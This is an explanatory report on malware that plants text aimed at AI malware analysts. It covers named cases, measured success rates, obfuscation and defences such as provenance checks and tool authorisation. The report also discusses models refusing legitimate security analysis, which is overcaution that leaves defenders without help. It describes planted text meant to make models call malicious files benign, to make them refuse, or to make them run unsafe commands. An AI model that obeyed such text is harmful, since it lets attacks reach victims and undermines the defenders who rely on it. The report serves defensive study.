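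Copying is poor evidence that the comment works, because the people who reused it may have had no way to check and risked little by including it. Unlike a virtual machine check, the comment doesn't stop the malware from running on any victim's machine. Its main drawback is that defenders can search for it, which is how Fetterman found the copies.

The numbers are also small. VirusTotal receives roughly 900 million files in 15 months, and Fetterman reported nine scripts with the copied comment. That count would miss any script with a reworded version. The figure of 84 counts files rather than attacks.

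The way Talos searches also affects what it can find. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the toolkit behind the collection. The toolkit searches information that others have already extracted, such as readable text from each file, sandbox records and antivirus labels, without downloading or running any malware. It has up to 24 filters, one of which looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems.

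This is a fast way to search a very large number of files, and it should find comments like FRUITSHELL's. It would probably miss text inside a program that was still packed. It could also miss text that influences a model without mentioning AI, such as GuardBreaker's comment, which is a request about weapons, or the misleading function names in the LOTUSLITE file, which look ordinary. The 84 files are therefore a minimum, and they probably overrepresent attackers who were open about what they were doing.

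### Which case came first?

Fetterman calls FRUITSHELL the first malware of this kind. It is about five months older than Skynet, which Check Point had earlier mistakenly described as the first attempt. De Bruin also said that nobody had tried it before Skynet. Check Point could easily have missed FRUITSHELL, since Google's public account of it came out five months after Check Point's report.

Check Point seems to have been the first to publicly describe an attack on an AI analyst, in June 2025. SentinelLABS credits Check Point with this but calls the malware it described, Skynet, a proof of concept. FRUITSHELL has a better claim to be the first used in real attacks, because Google found it in active use and Skynet looks unfinished.

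The fake add-on that Koi found could change this order. Its attacker first uploaded the package in February 2024, almost a year before FRUITSHELL. But Koi found the text for AI scanners in version 1.2.1, which came out after the package was first detected, and didn't give that version's release date. The text could therefore be older or newer than FRUITSHELL.

Gaslight and GuardBreaker are both linked to state-aligned groups. Gaslight was on VirusTotal in May 2026, three months before the first reports of GuardBreaker. Less than two years after the idea appeared in a simple public script, groups aligned with two governments were using it. They may have taken it from earlier malware or thought of it themselves, but neither used FRUITSHELL's wording.

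### How much of this is there?

The largest recent count of malware connected with AI comes from *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 collected 405 different files and found that 12 of them, or 3%, had appeared on customers' computers. The other 393 were known only from places such as VirusTotal and research collections.

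Many of those 393 files were demonstrations by researchers, often with settings that would have made them useless in an attack. Companies had submitted others to test their own defences. A third group of files used the name of a popular AI product to attract victims but contained conventional malware.

The survey covers much more than attacks on AI analysts. Unit 42 included any file in which AI was part of the malware, its delivery or its branding, so a hidden cryptocurrency miner could qualify because its file name mentioned ChatGPT. The 12 files on customers' machines included a fake recipe application and seven versions of a ransomware program that its makers may have written with AI help. Unit 42 doesn't describe text aimed at an AI analyst in any of the 12. The fraction 12/405 is therefore not the share of attacks on AI analysts that reach real victims.

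Unit 42 published the survey in August 2026, but the survey's records from customers' computers run only from December 2024 to June 2025, before Gaslight, GuardBreaker and the June 2026 package campaigns. Unit 42 also searched by hash, so it would have missed a slightly altered copy on a customer's machine.

Even so, the survey shows why file counts can mislead. They can overstate the threat, because many uploads to VirusTotal come from experimenters, and Skynet and the flooded npm package may both be experiments. They can also understate it. The false recipe application was one file out of 405, but it turned up in more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. One widely distributed package with text aimed at AI analysts could matter more than all 84 files in Talos's collection.

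### Attempts and successes

News reports have sometimes treated an attempt as a success. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) presents the trick as successful in its headline and goes on to say that scanners skip the malicious code. The published findings about Hades show only what the attackers put in the packages and what they probably hoped for. JFrog's test makes the claim believable for some products, but it used a different sample. *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 2026) has a more careful title, which describes only the attackers' purpose.

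The evidence of intent is strong in most cases. A comment addressed to AI models serves no purpose for the computer running the code or for the victim, and 38 false system messages don't end up in a program by accident. It is harder to tell how serious the attackers were. Gaslight and GuardBreaker came from groups that attack real targets, and the package campaigns stole credentials. Skynet's author may have been joking, and some who copied FRUITSHELL's comment may have only hoped it would happen to help them avoid detection.

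Text aimed at an AI analyst could make a model give the attacker's preferred answer in a test, make a security product pass a malicious file, or expose a victim to an attack that the product would otherwise have stopped. The first has happened. Some products refused to analyse JFrog's file, and Talos reports that the best techniques worked in about 35% of its test runs. For the other two, there seems to be no public case in which investigators traced a missed attack to such text.

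That absence is only partly reassuring. The known cases are only those that somebody caught, and several finders were looking for this kind of text. If a scanner accepted a malicious file as clean, probably nobody would look at it again. Even if someone discovered the attack later, investigators would need a record of what the model had read and answered to know whether the text caused the mistake. A refusal is easier to trace if the company logs its scanner's refusals and someone reads the log.

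## How often do attacks on AI analysts work?

Published success rates for attacks on AI analysts range from zero to 86%, partly because researchers used different models, files and planted text. They also counted different outcomes as success, which can change the rate greatly even within one experiment.

### What counts as success

An attack succeeds most clearly when the AI analyst calls a malicious file benign. Getting the file marked "suspicious" instead of "malicious" can also help the attacker, because security teams usually handle the most severe alerts first and may leave the file for later. An attack might also make the analyst refuse to answer or stop before finishing its report. If the analyst can run commands, text in the file might get it to do something unsafe, such as damaging the computer it is working on.

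JFrog's test of the Shai-Hulud sample gives very different success rates under two of these definitions. None of the five models called the file benign, so by the strictest definition the attack never worked. If refusals count, it worked against two of the five. The GuardBreaker comment that ESET analysed was also meant to provoke a refusal, so a test that counted only benign verdicts would record it as a failure even if it stopped every analysis.

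Models sometimes refuse legitimate security work that contains no planted text, so testers who count refusals need to compare the counts with and without it. Cisco Talos reported in August 2026 that higher reasoning settings, which let a model work longer before answering, sometimes led to weaker or blocked responses to defenders' questions.

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict measure, which counts only malicious verdicts that become benign, and a softer one, which counts any downgrade. A false but plausible account of a program changed 30 of 35 malicious verdicts to benign on one model. Two other models mostly kept the malicious verdict but with less confidence. The 86% at the top of the published range is therefore a strict rate, but it applies to only one of the three models.

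### Malware the models would have missed anyway

AI analysts miss some malware even without an attack. Project Ire missed 74% of the malicious files in its harder test. If a researcher planted text in files like those and counted every benign verdict as a successful attack, they would report a high success rate even if the text had no effect.

Cloudflare runs small programs on its network for customers, and in March 2026 it found scripts containing text addressed to AI reviewers. For *Adversarial deception* (2026), its researchers added similar text to 100 known malicious or abusive scripts, then collected verdicts from seven unnamed models in 18,400 calls. Without the text, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts on average. With it, average detection fell to 53.3% in the worst group of tests. The attack's success rate could therefore be reported as 46.7% (the share of scripts missed),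 14 percentage points (the drop in detection) or 21% (the drop relative to detection without the text).

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All malicious scripts missed | 100 − 53.3 | 46.7% |
| Extra scripts missed | 67.3 − 53.3 | 14.0% |
| Detections lost | 14.0 / 67.3 | 20.8% |

The 46.7% includes scripts that the models would have missed without the attack. The 14.0% is more useful to a defender who wants to know how much more malware would get through. The 20.8% is the closest to the strict measure in *ALIBI*, because both start from files that the model had detected.

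Even the 14.0% may be too high, because Cloudflare's grouping probably put more large files in the worst group than in the baseline, and the models did much worse on large files with or without planted text. But Cloudflare also left out responses that didn't follow the required format, including refusals and garbled text from some models. An automated system that needs a clear "malicious" verdict to block a script might let the script through in these cases, and counting them as failures would raise the rate.

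The effect also varied widely between models. The most vulnerable model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%, while small amounts of text barely affected one of the stronger models. Heavy use of the text often backfired because the models treated it as a sign of fraud. Cloudflare concluded that, for most of the leading models, such text helped defenders detect attacks more than it helped attackers hide them.

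### Tests of text from real malware

Check Point Research ran the first public test in June 2025, on the Skynet sample. The researchers made sure that OpenAI's o3 had no access to anything it could damage, then had it examine the code. The model did not follow the planted instruction and continued the analysis. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave a similar result.

This was a demonstration on one file. Even if the text worked in half of all runs, two tests would both fail a quarter of the time. The researchers also thought the text was badly written, so its failure is weak evidence about better attempts. They expected attempts to become more common and more sophisticated, as sandbox evasion had.

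Fetterman reported that the best techniques in Talos's tests steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. The rate for a typical technique must be lower. The 35% may include outcomes that fall short of a clean verdict, so it isn't directly comparable with the 86% from *ALIBI*.

If the text works in 35% of runs, it might work every time on 35% of files and never on the rest, or it might have a 35% chance of working each time a model reads any file. Suppose a defender analyses every file three times and accepts it only if all three runs find nothing wrong. In the first case, 35% of files still get through, but in the second only about 4% do (0.35³), if the runs are independent.

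### How much verdicts vary without an attack

Models can give different verdicts on the same file, and testers can mistake this variation for the effect of an attack. *MARS* (Choi, 2026), by the researcher who led the *ALIBI* study, measured both the variation and the effect of attacks. Choi collected evidence such as imported functions and readable text from Windows and Linux programs and gave it to language models in two set-ups. In one, the model chose a verdict directly. In the other, it listed claims about the program, such as "contacts a server", and a fixed formula turned the claims into a verdict.

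Choi tested the attack on three models using 182 files, half of them malicious. Adding instruction-like text to the evidence from the malicious files raised the share of those files that triggered an alert by 3.0 percentage points with direct verdicts and lowered it by 1.5 points with the formula. Both changes were small enough to be chance. Choi counted both "suspicious" and "malicious" as alerts, so these figures don't capture drops from "malicious" to "suspicious".

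An attack can work well against one model even when its average effect across models is small. With the formula, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised alerts on 44 malicious files when the text was absent, and it lost 28 of those alerts when the text was present. Gemma4-31B lost 5 of 75, and GLM-5.2 lost none of 64. The three models lost 33 alerts altogether, but their total fell by only about four, so they must have raised about 29 alerts on files they had previously let through.

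Choi also ran each of three models ten times on 59 files with no planted text. Depending on the model and set-up, 36.7% to 93.1% of files got the same verdict in all ten runs. With the formula, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same alert decision in all ten runs for 46 of the 59 files. Random variation may explain some of its 28 lost alerts, but probably not most.

In the same experiment, removing some of the usual signs of malware from the evidence reduced alerts on malicious files far more than adding instructions did. The removal lowered alerts by 10.0 points with direct verdicts and 29.2 points with the formula. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* reports a similar difference. In April 2026, its researchers failed every time they tried to mislead Claude Opus 4.6 with planted instructions, but heavy obfuscation often defeated the same model.

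| Test | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check Point Research | Model follows the planted instruction | 0 of 2 models |
| Fetterman | Outcome in the attacker's favour | About 35% of runs for the best techniques |
| Cloudflare | Malicious script goes undetected | Detection fell from 67.3% to 53.3% at worst |
| Choi and colleagues, *ALIBI* | Malicious verdict becomes benign | 30 of 35 on one model |
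| Choi, *MARS* | Malicious file no longer raises an alert | No clear average change, but one model lost 28 of 44 in one set-up |
| Elastic Security Labs | Model stops early or reaches a wrong conclusion | No attempt succeeded |

### Can the models read obfuscated code?

Old-fashioned obfuscation may therefore hinder AI analysts more than text addressed to them does. Researchers have measured this in several ways, mostly on small programs.

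*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) describes the largest collection of obfuscated programs, with more than two million versions of 2,092 short coding-exercise programs, made using combinations of six common kinds of obfuscation. The researchers asked nine language models to make the decompiled code readable again. Models trained to reason step by step held up best as the obfuscation got heavier. At the heaviest level, DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.89% for preserving the program's meaning, compared with 58.30% for a model trained specifically to remove obfuscation. These scores measure similarity to the original, so they don't mean that DeepSeek-R1 restored 63% of the programs correctly. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, were also old by 2026.

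Elastic Security Labs tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on versions of a single password-checking program obfuscated in different ways. The model had to recover the password without running the program. It succeeded on the plain version, on four of six versions with one kind of obfuscation, on three of six with two kinds, and on none of seven with heavier layers. When the researchers used stronger obfuscation settings on six of the versions it had solved, the model still solved all six, although one cost 4.5 times as much.

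A second copy of the model supervised the work and stopped runs that seemed to be making no progress. The researchers thought some of these might have succeeded with a bigger budget and some guidance. But a company that has to examine many files also has a limited budget. The plain version cost $0.43 to solve. Successful runs cost $2.39 on average and failed ones $4.83. At $2.39 a file, analysing the two million files that VirusTotal receives each day would cost nearly $4.8 million a day. Most files wouldn't need that much work, but obfuscation can still protect malware from a model that is able to read it by making analysis too expensive at this scale.

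*CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave models five minutes and three attempts to find the password or key that a small program would accept. The models could run the programs as well as read them. Of twelve programs generated for the test, GPT-5.5 solved 11, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 solved five. Six of the twelve were harder, with obstacles such as misleading branches and instructions that stayed encrypted until the program ran. GPT-5.5 solved five of those, Claude Opus 4.7 two and Kimi K2 one. The longest of the twelve had only 54 lines of source code, so these results can't be applied directly to malware with thousands of functions.

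The best models appear to come close to top human analysts at explaining compact programs. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two such programs that human analysts had already studied, and scored each written explanation on seven points. Each model analysed each program five times. For GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, the researchers could rule out, on both programs, an average score more than one point below that of the top human analysts. The other six models were less consistent.

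Human analysts kept returning to the same functions, while the successful models fetched code from all over the program and rarely looked at it again. That approach needs a lot of room in the context window, which is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that, depending on the type of program, between 1.9% and 39.1% would overflow a million-token window even after decompilation. Disassembled code took up about twice as much space as decompiled code.

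These tests offer little evidence about packing. A better model may not help with a packed file unless it can also unpack it. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) reports that many researchers leave obfuscated programs out of their tests because they are difficult for language models. The review also cites a finding that two common kinds of obfuscation each reduced decompilation success rates by more than 70%.

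### Are newer models closing the gap?

Newer models have improved greatly at reverse engineering in general, as OpenAI's did on SRE-Bench. Kimi K2 came last in *CrackMeBench*, while Kimi K3 matched the best people in the comparison by Doria and colleagues, but the two tests differ too much to measure Kimi's improvement.

Benkraouda and colleagues tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 challenges and found that newer, larger or more expensive models weren't reliably better. On hard challenges, the models usually mapped the program's structure but failed to understand what the code did. More time, persistence or reasoning effort helped few of these runs succeed. Some successes may have come from memory, because the models could reproduce answers to one public set of challenges from the descriptions alone.

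The gap has probably almost closed for small programs with light obfuscation. There is less evidence for heavy obfuscation, because nobody seems to have tested successive generations of models on the same heavily obfuscated malware. Elastic's report of complete failure on seven versions covers one model in April 2026, which had a limited budget and couldn't run the program. A current model with a debugger would probably solve some of them, but using it on every suspicious file could still cost too much.

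### Why general attack rates may not transfer

Model developers publish results of general attacks on their models in system cards or model cards. Cisco argued in May 2026 that the benchmarks behind these documents cover only a narrow part of what attackers do. It tested 15 leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Single-message attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could adapt over several messages, success rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%, and the models' ranking changed.

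Neither range is a good estimate for malware analysis. Cisco's attackers conversed with the model, whereas malware authors leave text in a file and may never learn how the model answered. The single-message tests are closer to this. But if malware authors can test files on an AI analyst before release, as they have long done with antivirus products, they can also adapt their text to its answers.

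The attackers also have different goals. General tests often measure whether someone can get a model to produce material it should refuse. An attacker facing a malware analyst may instead want it to call a malicious file benign. "This file is benign" is an acceptable answer when it's true, so training a model to avoid harmful answers may not prevent it from giving that one wrongly. Such training could even help some attackers. A model that refuses every mention of weapons would do well in many general safety tests, but it would be an easy target for text like the GuardBreaker comment.

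Attackers can also make up for a low success rate by sending more files. If the lowest of Cisco's rates, 2.19%, applied to malicious files, an attacker who sent 1,000 different files could expect about 22 to get past the model, though other defences might still catch them.

### The missing measurements

There seems to be no public estimate of how many malicious files AI analysts have missed because of planted text. Companies could begin to make one from their own records by finding malicious files that their AI analyst had cleared, checking them for planted text, and analysing them again with and without the text. They would need to run each version several times, because ordinary variation between runs could otherwise look like an effect of the text.

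Nearly all the published experiments test a model, or a model with a few tools, rather than a complete security product. A product may combine the model's answer with signatures and sandbox results, which could catch a malicious file that the model missed. It may also truncate a long file before passing it to the model, or treat a refusal as a clean result. The success rate against the whole product could therefore be lower or higher than the rate against its model. Cloudflare noted that model hosts often process requests and answers in ways that could change its results. Even JFrog's test used general assistants rather than malware scanners.

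Researchers have also seldom repeated these tests over time. Choi gave models the same evidence from malicious files on two occasions, without planted text, and found that 91.8% of the direct verdicts and 98.0% of the decisions to raise an alert matched. Those results are fairly stable, but nobody seems to have published the same comparison with planted text. A provider can also change a model without changing its name, or remove it. One provider withdrew two of the models Choi tested, so nobody can repeat those runs through that service.

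## Which defences protect an AI analyst?

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the file's text together. If engineers could separate the two completely, they could fix the problem once, as they did with an older attack called SQL injection. In that attack, a visitor types a database command into a web form, and the website passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can now send their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

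In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the centre's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have such a fix. A language model predicts the next fragment of text from everything it has received, whoever wrote it. David C therefore advised builders to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

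This argument rests on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a different design in future. Models have also become better at ignoring crude commands. But even a perfect separation wouldn't be enough for malware analysis, because the model would still have to read the attacker's text as evidence, and that text could be false.

### Marking the file's content as data

The simplest defence is to mark where the file's content begins and ends and tell the model not to follow any instructions inside it. This helps, but it isn't reliable. The prompts in Choi's MARS experiments marked the evidence as untrusted, but planted instructions suppressed most of one model's alerts in one set-up.

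*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured the effect of marking more directly. It introduced RARE-Bench, a set of small, harmless Linux programs that each come in three matched versions. One is clean, one has harmless additions, and one has content meant to mislead an AI analyst. All three pass the same behavioural tests, so if a model treats the misleading version differently, the changed content is the likely reason.

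An exploratory study of 30 of these programs used 11,520 calls to four models to compare an unprotected system with several protected ones. The most elaborate combined firmer instructions, structured records, a filter for text that resembled a prompt, and a check of the finished answer. Models accepted the planted content in 38 of 480 cases without protection and in 28 of 480 with the full combination. The final check corrected none of those 28 answers, usually because it examined the wrong part. A system with only the firmer instructions gave slightly more answers that were both safe and correct.

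The main test used 20 new programs and two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, giving 40 adversarial cases and 40 clean ones. The planted text tried to make the model use its tools unsafely. When the system mixed the file's content with the rest of the prompt, the models proposed the unsafe action in 35 of the adversarial cases and none of the clean ones. When it showed the content only as data, apart from the analyst's instructions, they still proposed the action in 15 adversarial cases. Marking content as data is worth doing, since it takes little effort and removed more than half of the unsafe proposals. But no company should let an agent run commands freely while planted text still succeeds this often.

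### Flagging text addressed to an AI

Defenders can also search for the planted text. The text can mislead a model only if the model can read it, but it needn't be readable in the original file, because an AI analyst may unpack a program or decode its data before reading it. Fetterman is therefore nearly right that such text must always be plain text, but the claim that it is always detectable depends on what the filter examines. The filter has to check what the model is about to read at each step, as well as the original file.

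The second part doesn't follow from the first. People can phrase the same request in endless ways, which is why David C warned against lists of forbidden phrases. Santos-Grueiro cites an experiment by Crawford and McClure in which detection found all 20 attacks in plain lists of a program's text, but only 15 of 24 functions with planted text in decompiled code. When attacks were adapted to a classifier trained to spot them, 13 of 20 got past it.

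In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recently published defences and found that adaptive attackers could get past all of them, although most had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations.

Filters are also better suited to catching planted commands than false accounts of what a program does. A false account doesn't have to mention AI and can resemble ordinary product documentation, so a filter that flagged such wording would flag genuine documentation too. But Choi and colleagues found that planted commands turned none of the 35 malicious verdicts benign on the model that a false account fooled most often.

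Legitimate projects also contain instructions for AI tools. Many programmers now keep a file of directions for coding agents beside their code, and the skills that VirusTotal examined are themselves instructions for an agent. A package scanner that treated all such instructions as attacks would raise many false alarms, much as older scanners could when they flagged games that check for debuggers.

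Context makes the flag more useful. There is little reason for a compiled program to contain text assuring an AI that the program is harmless, and Koi's scanner caught the fake code-checking add-on because of a sentence like this. A comment describing arithmetic is even more suspicious in a script that does none. A flag is a good reason to examine a file more closely, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the file is safe.

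### Limiting what the AI may do

David C put more weight on limiting the damage when hostile text does reach the model, using safeguards that don't depend on a language model. The article repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For an AI analyst, that person is the malware's author, so the model should have roughly the powers its operators would give a known attacker.

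Santos-Grueiro tested a control of this kind as part of RARE-Guard, a set of defences built around the model. The model can't run tools itself, so it submits a request that names the tool, the settings, the purpose and the supporting evidence. An ordinary program then checks the request against a list of permitted tools, what the human analyst has allowed, and resource limits. It refuses requests for an unrestricted command line or for a network address chosen by the attacker. Planted text may persuade the model to make a request, but it can't change the fixed rules that the program applies.

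This program rejected all 15 unsafe proposals that remained after marking. It also approved all 40 matching requests from the analyst, though the models completed the analyst's task in only eight of those cases. In a later test with real reverse-engineering tools, the planted text reached the models in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action, so that test adds nothing to the evidence from the 15 rejections. Fifteen is a small number, but a control with fixed rules depends less on chance than a model does. It is more likely to fail because of a badly written rule or a permitted tool that turns out to be dangerous.

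Authorisation protects the analyst's computers much better than it protects the verdict. An AI analyst must be able to call a file benign, so it can do so wrongly without using a forbidden tool. Its operators can still limit the effect of a benign verdict, for example by running the other checks on the file regardless.

### Three tools and one string

Defenders have to check the claims behind a verdict to protect the verdict itself. RARE-Guard does this with two rules. The first, Support Gate, tests whether the model has cited the right kind of evidence. Text in a file shows only that the text is there. The model has to cite code that the program can reach to establish that the program can do something, and a record of the program running to establish that it did.

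The second rule, Provenance Gate, also considers where the evidence came from. Suppose a harmless program contains one string that mentions stealing passwords. A tool that lists text reports the string, a decompiler shows it as a value in the reconstructed code, and a third tool copies it into a summary as a possible capability. The model now has three records that agree, but only because all three tools read the same few bytes, so together they are one piece of evidence.

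The difference between the rules is in how they count. Let Q be the records that qualify as support for a claim, and let root(r) be the place in the program that record r came from. Then:

Support Gate counts |Q|

Provenance Gate counts |{root(r) : r ∈ Q}|

If a claim needed at least two pieces of support, the three records in the example would be enough under the first count, which gives 3, but not under the second, which gives 1.

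This works only if the system tracks where each record came from. RARE-Guard gives every record a label and keeps the table of origins outside the model, where neither the model nor the file's text can change it. If the model cites a label that isn't in the table, the claim fails. A broader version of the rule also groups records that come from different places in the program but derive from a common earlier source.

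| Test | False claims accepted by Support Gate | False claims accepted by Provenance Gate | True claims accepted by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 programs, two models | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 16 further programs, two models, three real tools | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

Both rules were applied to the same draft reports with the same citations, so the improvement came from the grouping. Santos-Grueiro confirmed this by giving every record a separate, made-up origin. Provenance Gate then gave the same result as Support Gate in all 384 comparisons.

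The second test used Ghidra, r2pipe and angr, three tools that reverse engineers use to examine programs. When the models received records from only one tool, none of the 48 drafts had enough support for the false claim to pass Support Gate. The claim passed only when the system combined all three tools' output, so the extra tools made the analysis look better supported than it was. Relying on one tool would still be a poor defence, because it can lose true findings. Support Gate accepted all 16 true claims with Ghidra's records alone, but only nine with r2pipe's and five with angr's.

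The test also revealed two ways the protection could fail. In half of the 32 cases, the records came from different places but shared a source. The simpler grouping rule accepted all 16 of those false claims, which only the broader rule rejected. The draft reports also had a free-text field, which neither gate controlled, and the false claim appeared there in all 32 cases. Santos-Grueiro closed this gap by building the final report only from claims the gate had already checked.

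These results are very good, but the conditions favoured them. The programs were synthetic and harmless, the tasks were short, and the tests of the gates used only two models. Santos-Grueiro had also recorded the relevant origins in advance. Provenance Gate can't find a connection that nobody recorded, and it can't establish that two separate clues are independent, because one malware author may have written both, as with the clues planted in Olympic Destroyer. Both gates also accepted false claims about six of 32 clean cases and four of 32 cases with harmless additions, where shared origins weren't the problem.

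The tests leave out much of what an attacker might do. In the published examples, harmless programs are wrongly said to have harmful abilities, whereas malware authors usually want the opposite mistake. No attacker tried to adapt to RARE-Guard either. Another control is meant to prevent a stored guess from later becoming a confirmed finding without new evidence. All 16 stored guesses kept their status, but no model attempted an improper promotion, so the tests don't show whether the control would block one. This matters for agents that keep notes through a long investigation, as Google's now does.

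The principle should still apply to false claims that a file is harmless, because a file's description of itself is weak evidence that it is either malicious or benign. Choi and colleagues also recommended provenance checks, after a prompt telling the model to verify what it read reduced false benign verdicts by only about half.

### Scoring claims with a formula

A more drastic option is to let the model describe the evidence but not choose the verdict. In MARS (October 2026), Choi used a fixed formula for this. The model gives each of its claims about a file a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and the formula adds up the results:

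score = sum over all claims of (category weight × severity multiplier)

Suppose the model reports suspicious use of system functions (weight 2.2) at severity 4 (multiplier 1.25) and a network address (weight 1.0) at severity 3 (multiplier 1.0). The score is 2.2 × 1.25 + 1.0 × 1.0 = 3.75. For the model GLM-5.2, a score of at least 3.025 counts as suspicious and at least 6.05 as malicious, so this file raises an alert. If the model rates the first claim at severity 2 in another run, the multiplier drops to 0.75 and the score to 2.65, and the same formula classifies the same file as benign.

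Choi compared this method with asking for a verdict directly, using 1,195 Windows and Linux programs and six models. Direct verdicts were more accurate with every model, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. They also gave more consistent alerts when Choi repeated part of the test. One likely reason for the accuracy gap is that the formula discards everything the model noticed except categories and severities. A better formula might narrow the gap, but adjusting the threshold to suit the test files didn't close it.

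The test files were also fairly easy to sort. A simple classifier using five basic facts about each file, such as its size and the processor type it was built for, was more accurate than the formula's average result. The comparison between the two methods is therefore more informative than either method's accuracy.

The formula's advantage is that people can inspect and revise it. Choi recomputed 9,456 stored verdicts exactly, including 2,366 from two models that their provider had since withdrawn. If defenders learn that attackers are faking one kind of evidence, they can reduce its weight and rescore old files without running a model again. Rescoring could help them find earlier victims of the trick, but it offers little protection the first time an attacker uses a new trick.

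MARS can also ask the model to review its claims against the evidence. The version Choi tested didn't use this review in the verdict, so the results don't show whether it would help. Choi noted that the review may repeat the model's mistakes, because the same family of model reads much the same material both times.

### When the model refuses or fails

None of these checks helps if the model gives no answer, which is what the GuardBreaker comment that ESET analysed was meant to cause. If the scanner then holds the file for another examination instead of passing it as clean, the attacker gains only time.

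Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* (August 2026) points out, however, that a refusal can slow or halt an investigation, and that an attacker may finish the attack while the case waits for a person. The newsletter recommends that security teams control their own guardrails instead of depending on the model provider's. This would probably reduce refusals, but providers have reason to be cautious because anyone can claim to be a defender.

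A second model may be enough in some cases, since only some of the AI products in JFrog's test refused to read the file. But another model can't correct a fault elsewhere in the system. In Choi's experiment, 11 malicious files got no usable answer from any of the six models. The software that gathered evidence had no limit on the total amount, and it collected 2.9 to 25.2 megabytes of text for each of these files.

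Adding agents may even increase the risk. Santos-Grueiro cites work by Chang and colleagues in which planted instructions led to unwanted code execution far more often in a multi-agent system than with a single agent.

A second examination also has to be practical at high volume. Apart from the 11 oversized files, 0.34% of Choi's requests failed. At VirusTotal's two million files a day, that rate would produce about 6,800 failures daily. Reviewing them by hand, at ten minutes each, would take more than 1,100 hours a day. Most second examinations would therefore have to be automatic too, perhaps in a sandbox, with people seeing only the cases that remained unclear. ESET also warned that attackers could push files towards human review to cause delays.

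Refusals and failures can warn of an attack if someone reviews them. David C recommended logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and its requests to use tools. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, and the failed attempts may reveal the attack.

### How much could the layers catch together?

There seems to be no published test of all these defences together on real malware. A made-up example can still show which figures matter most. Assume that 1,000 malicious files reach an AI analyst and that:

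- the AI wrongly calls 130 of them benign;
- it gives no usable answer for another 100;
- a second examination catches 80 of those 100 and wrongly passes 20;
- a separate detector, which examines every file, catches 70% of all the malicious ones.

Only the first figure is based on a measurement. It is close to the average miss rate for direct verdicts in MARS, where the files contained no planted text. The other three are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

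If the system treats a missing answer as clean, the AI step alone misses 130 + 100 = 230 files. Sending the unanswered files to a second examination reduces this to 130 + 20 = 150. The detector then gets a chance at those 150, and the final number depends on how often it misses the same files:

missed = 150 × P(detector misses a file, given that the earlier steps missed it)

If the detector's mistakes are independent of the AI's, this probability is 0.3, and 45 files get through. But the files that fooled the AI may also be unusually hard for the detector.

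| Defences | Calculation | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, with no answer treated as clean | 130 + 100 | 230 |
| AI with a second examination | 130 + 20 | 150 |
| The same, plus an independent detector | 150 × 0.3 | 45 |
| The same, but the detector misses 80% of these files | 150 × 0.8 | 120 |
| The same, but the detector misses all of these files | 150 × 1 | 150 |
| The second examination also passes all 100 unanswered files | 230 × 1 | 230 |

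The detector can have the same overall detection rate of 70% in every row that includes it. It misses 300 of the 1,000 files, and those 300 may include few or all of the files that the AI missed. A company therefore can't calculate how well the layers work together from their separate detection rates. It would have to test them on the same files.

Layers of defence can fail together even if an attack was designed for only one of them. When Choi and colleagues changed files to mislead language models, Windows Defender also missed ten of the 39 it had previously detected. They attributed this to the files' altered structure, not to the false story meant for the language models. Packing can likewise defeat signatures, static classifiers and AI analysts together. A sandbox better complements an AI that reads code because planted text doesn't affect the sandbox, though evasive malware may still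 fool it.

An extra detector also adds false alarms. Suppose the AI and the detector each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files, independently, and either can raise an alarm. Among 100,000 harmless files, they would raise 1,990 false alarms, compared with 1,000 for the AI alone. The company could cut this to about ten by blocking a file only when both flag it, but then an attacker would need to evade only one of them.

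## Where does the comparison with sandboxes and human analysts fail?

When Check Point Research described Skynet in June 2025, it predicted hundreds of attempts to evade AI analysts, because malware authors had responded to sandboxes with hundreds of evasion techniques.

The forecast has no deadline, and techniques are hard to count. Maffia and colleagues built a tool for older anti-analysis that recognised only 53 published techniques, so Check Point's "hundreds" probably includes many small variations. By October 2026, Fetterman had 84 files with text for AI analysts, but attackers in the publicly known cases had only about four aims, and several had copied the same two lines. The attackers have become more serious, though. Skynet looked like an experiment, but about a year later groups aligned with two governments were trying the same idea.

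Check Point also gave a reason to expect slow progress. It called malware authorship a "conservative craft", in which people reuse ten-year-old code. Many features that would frustrate analysts have never appeared in real malware, or appeared once and vanished.

SentinelLABS also expects more attempts as AI-assisted analysis becomes routine, and ESET expects attackers to go after any technology that affects their chances of success. Fetterman is calmer and thinks defenders should keep their AI tools but build them to treat text in a file only as evidence.

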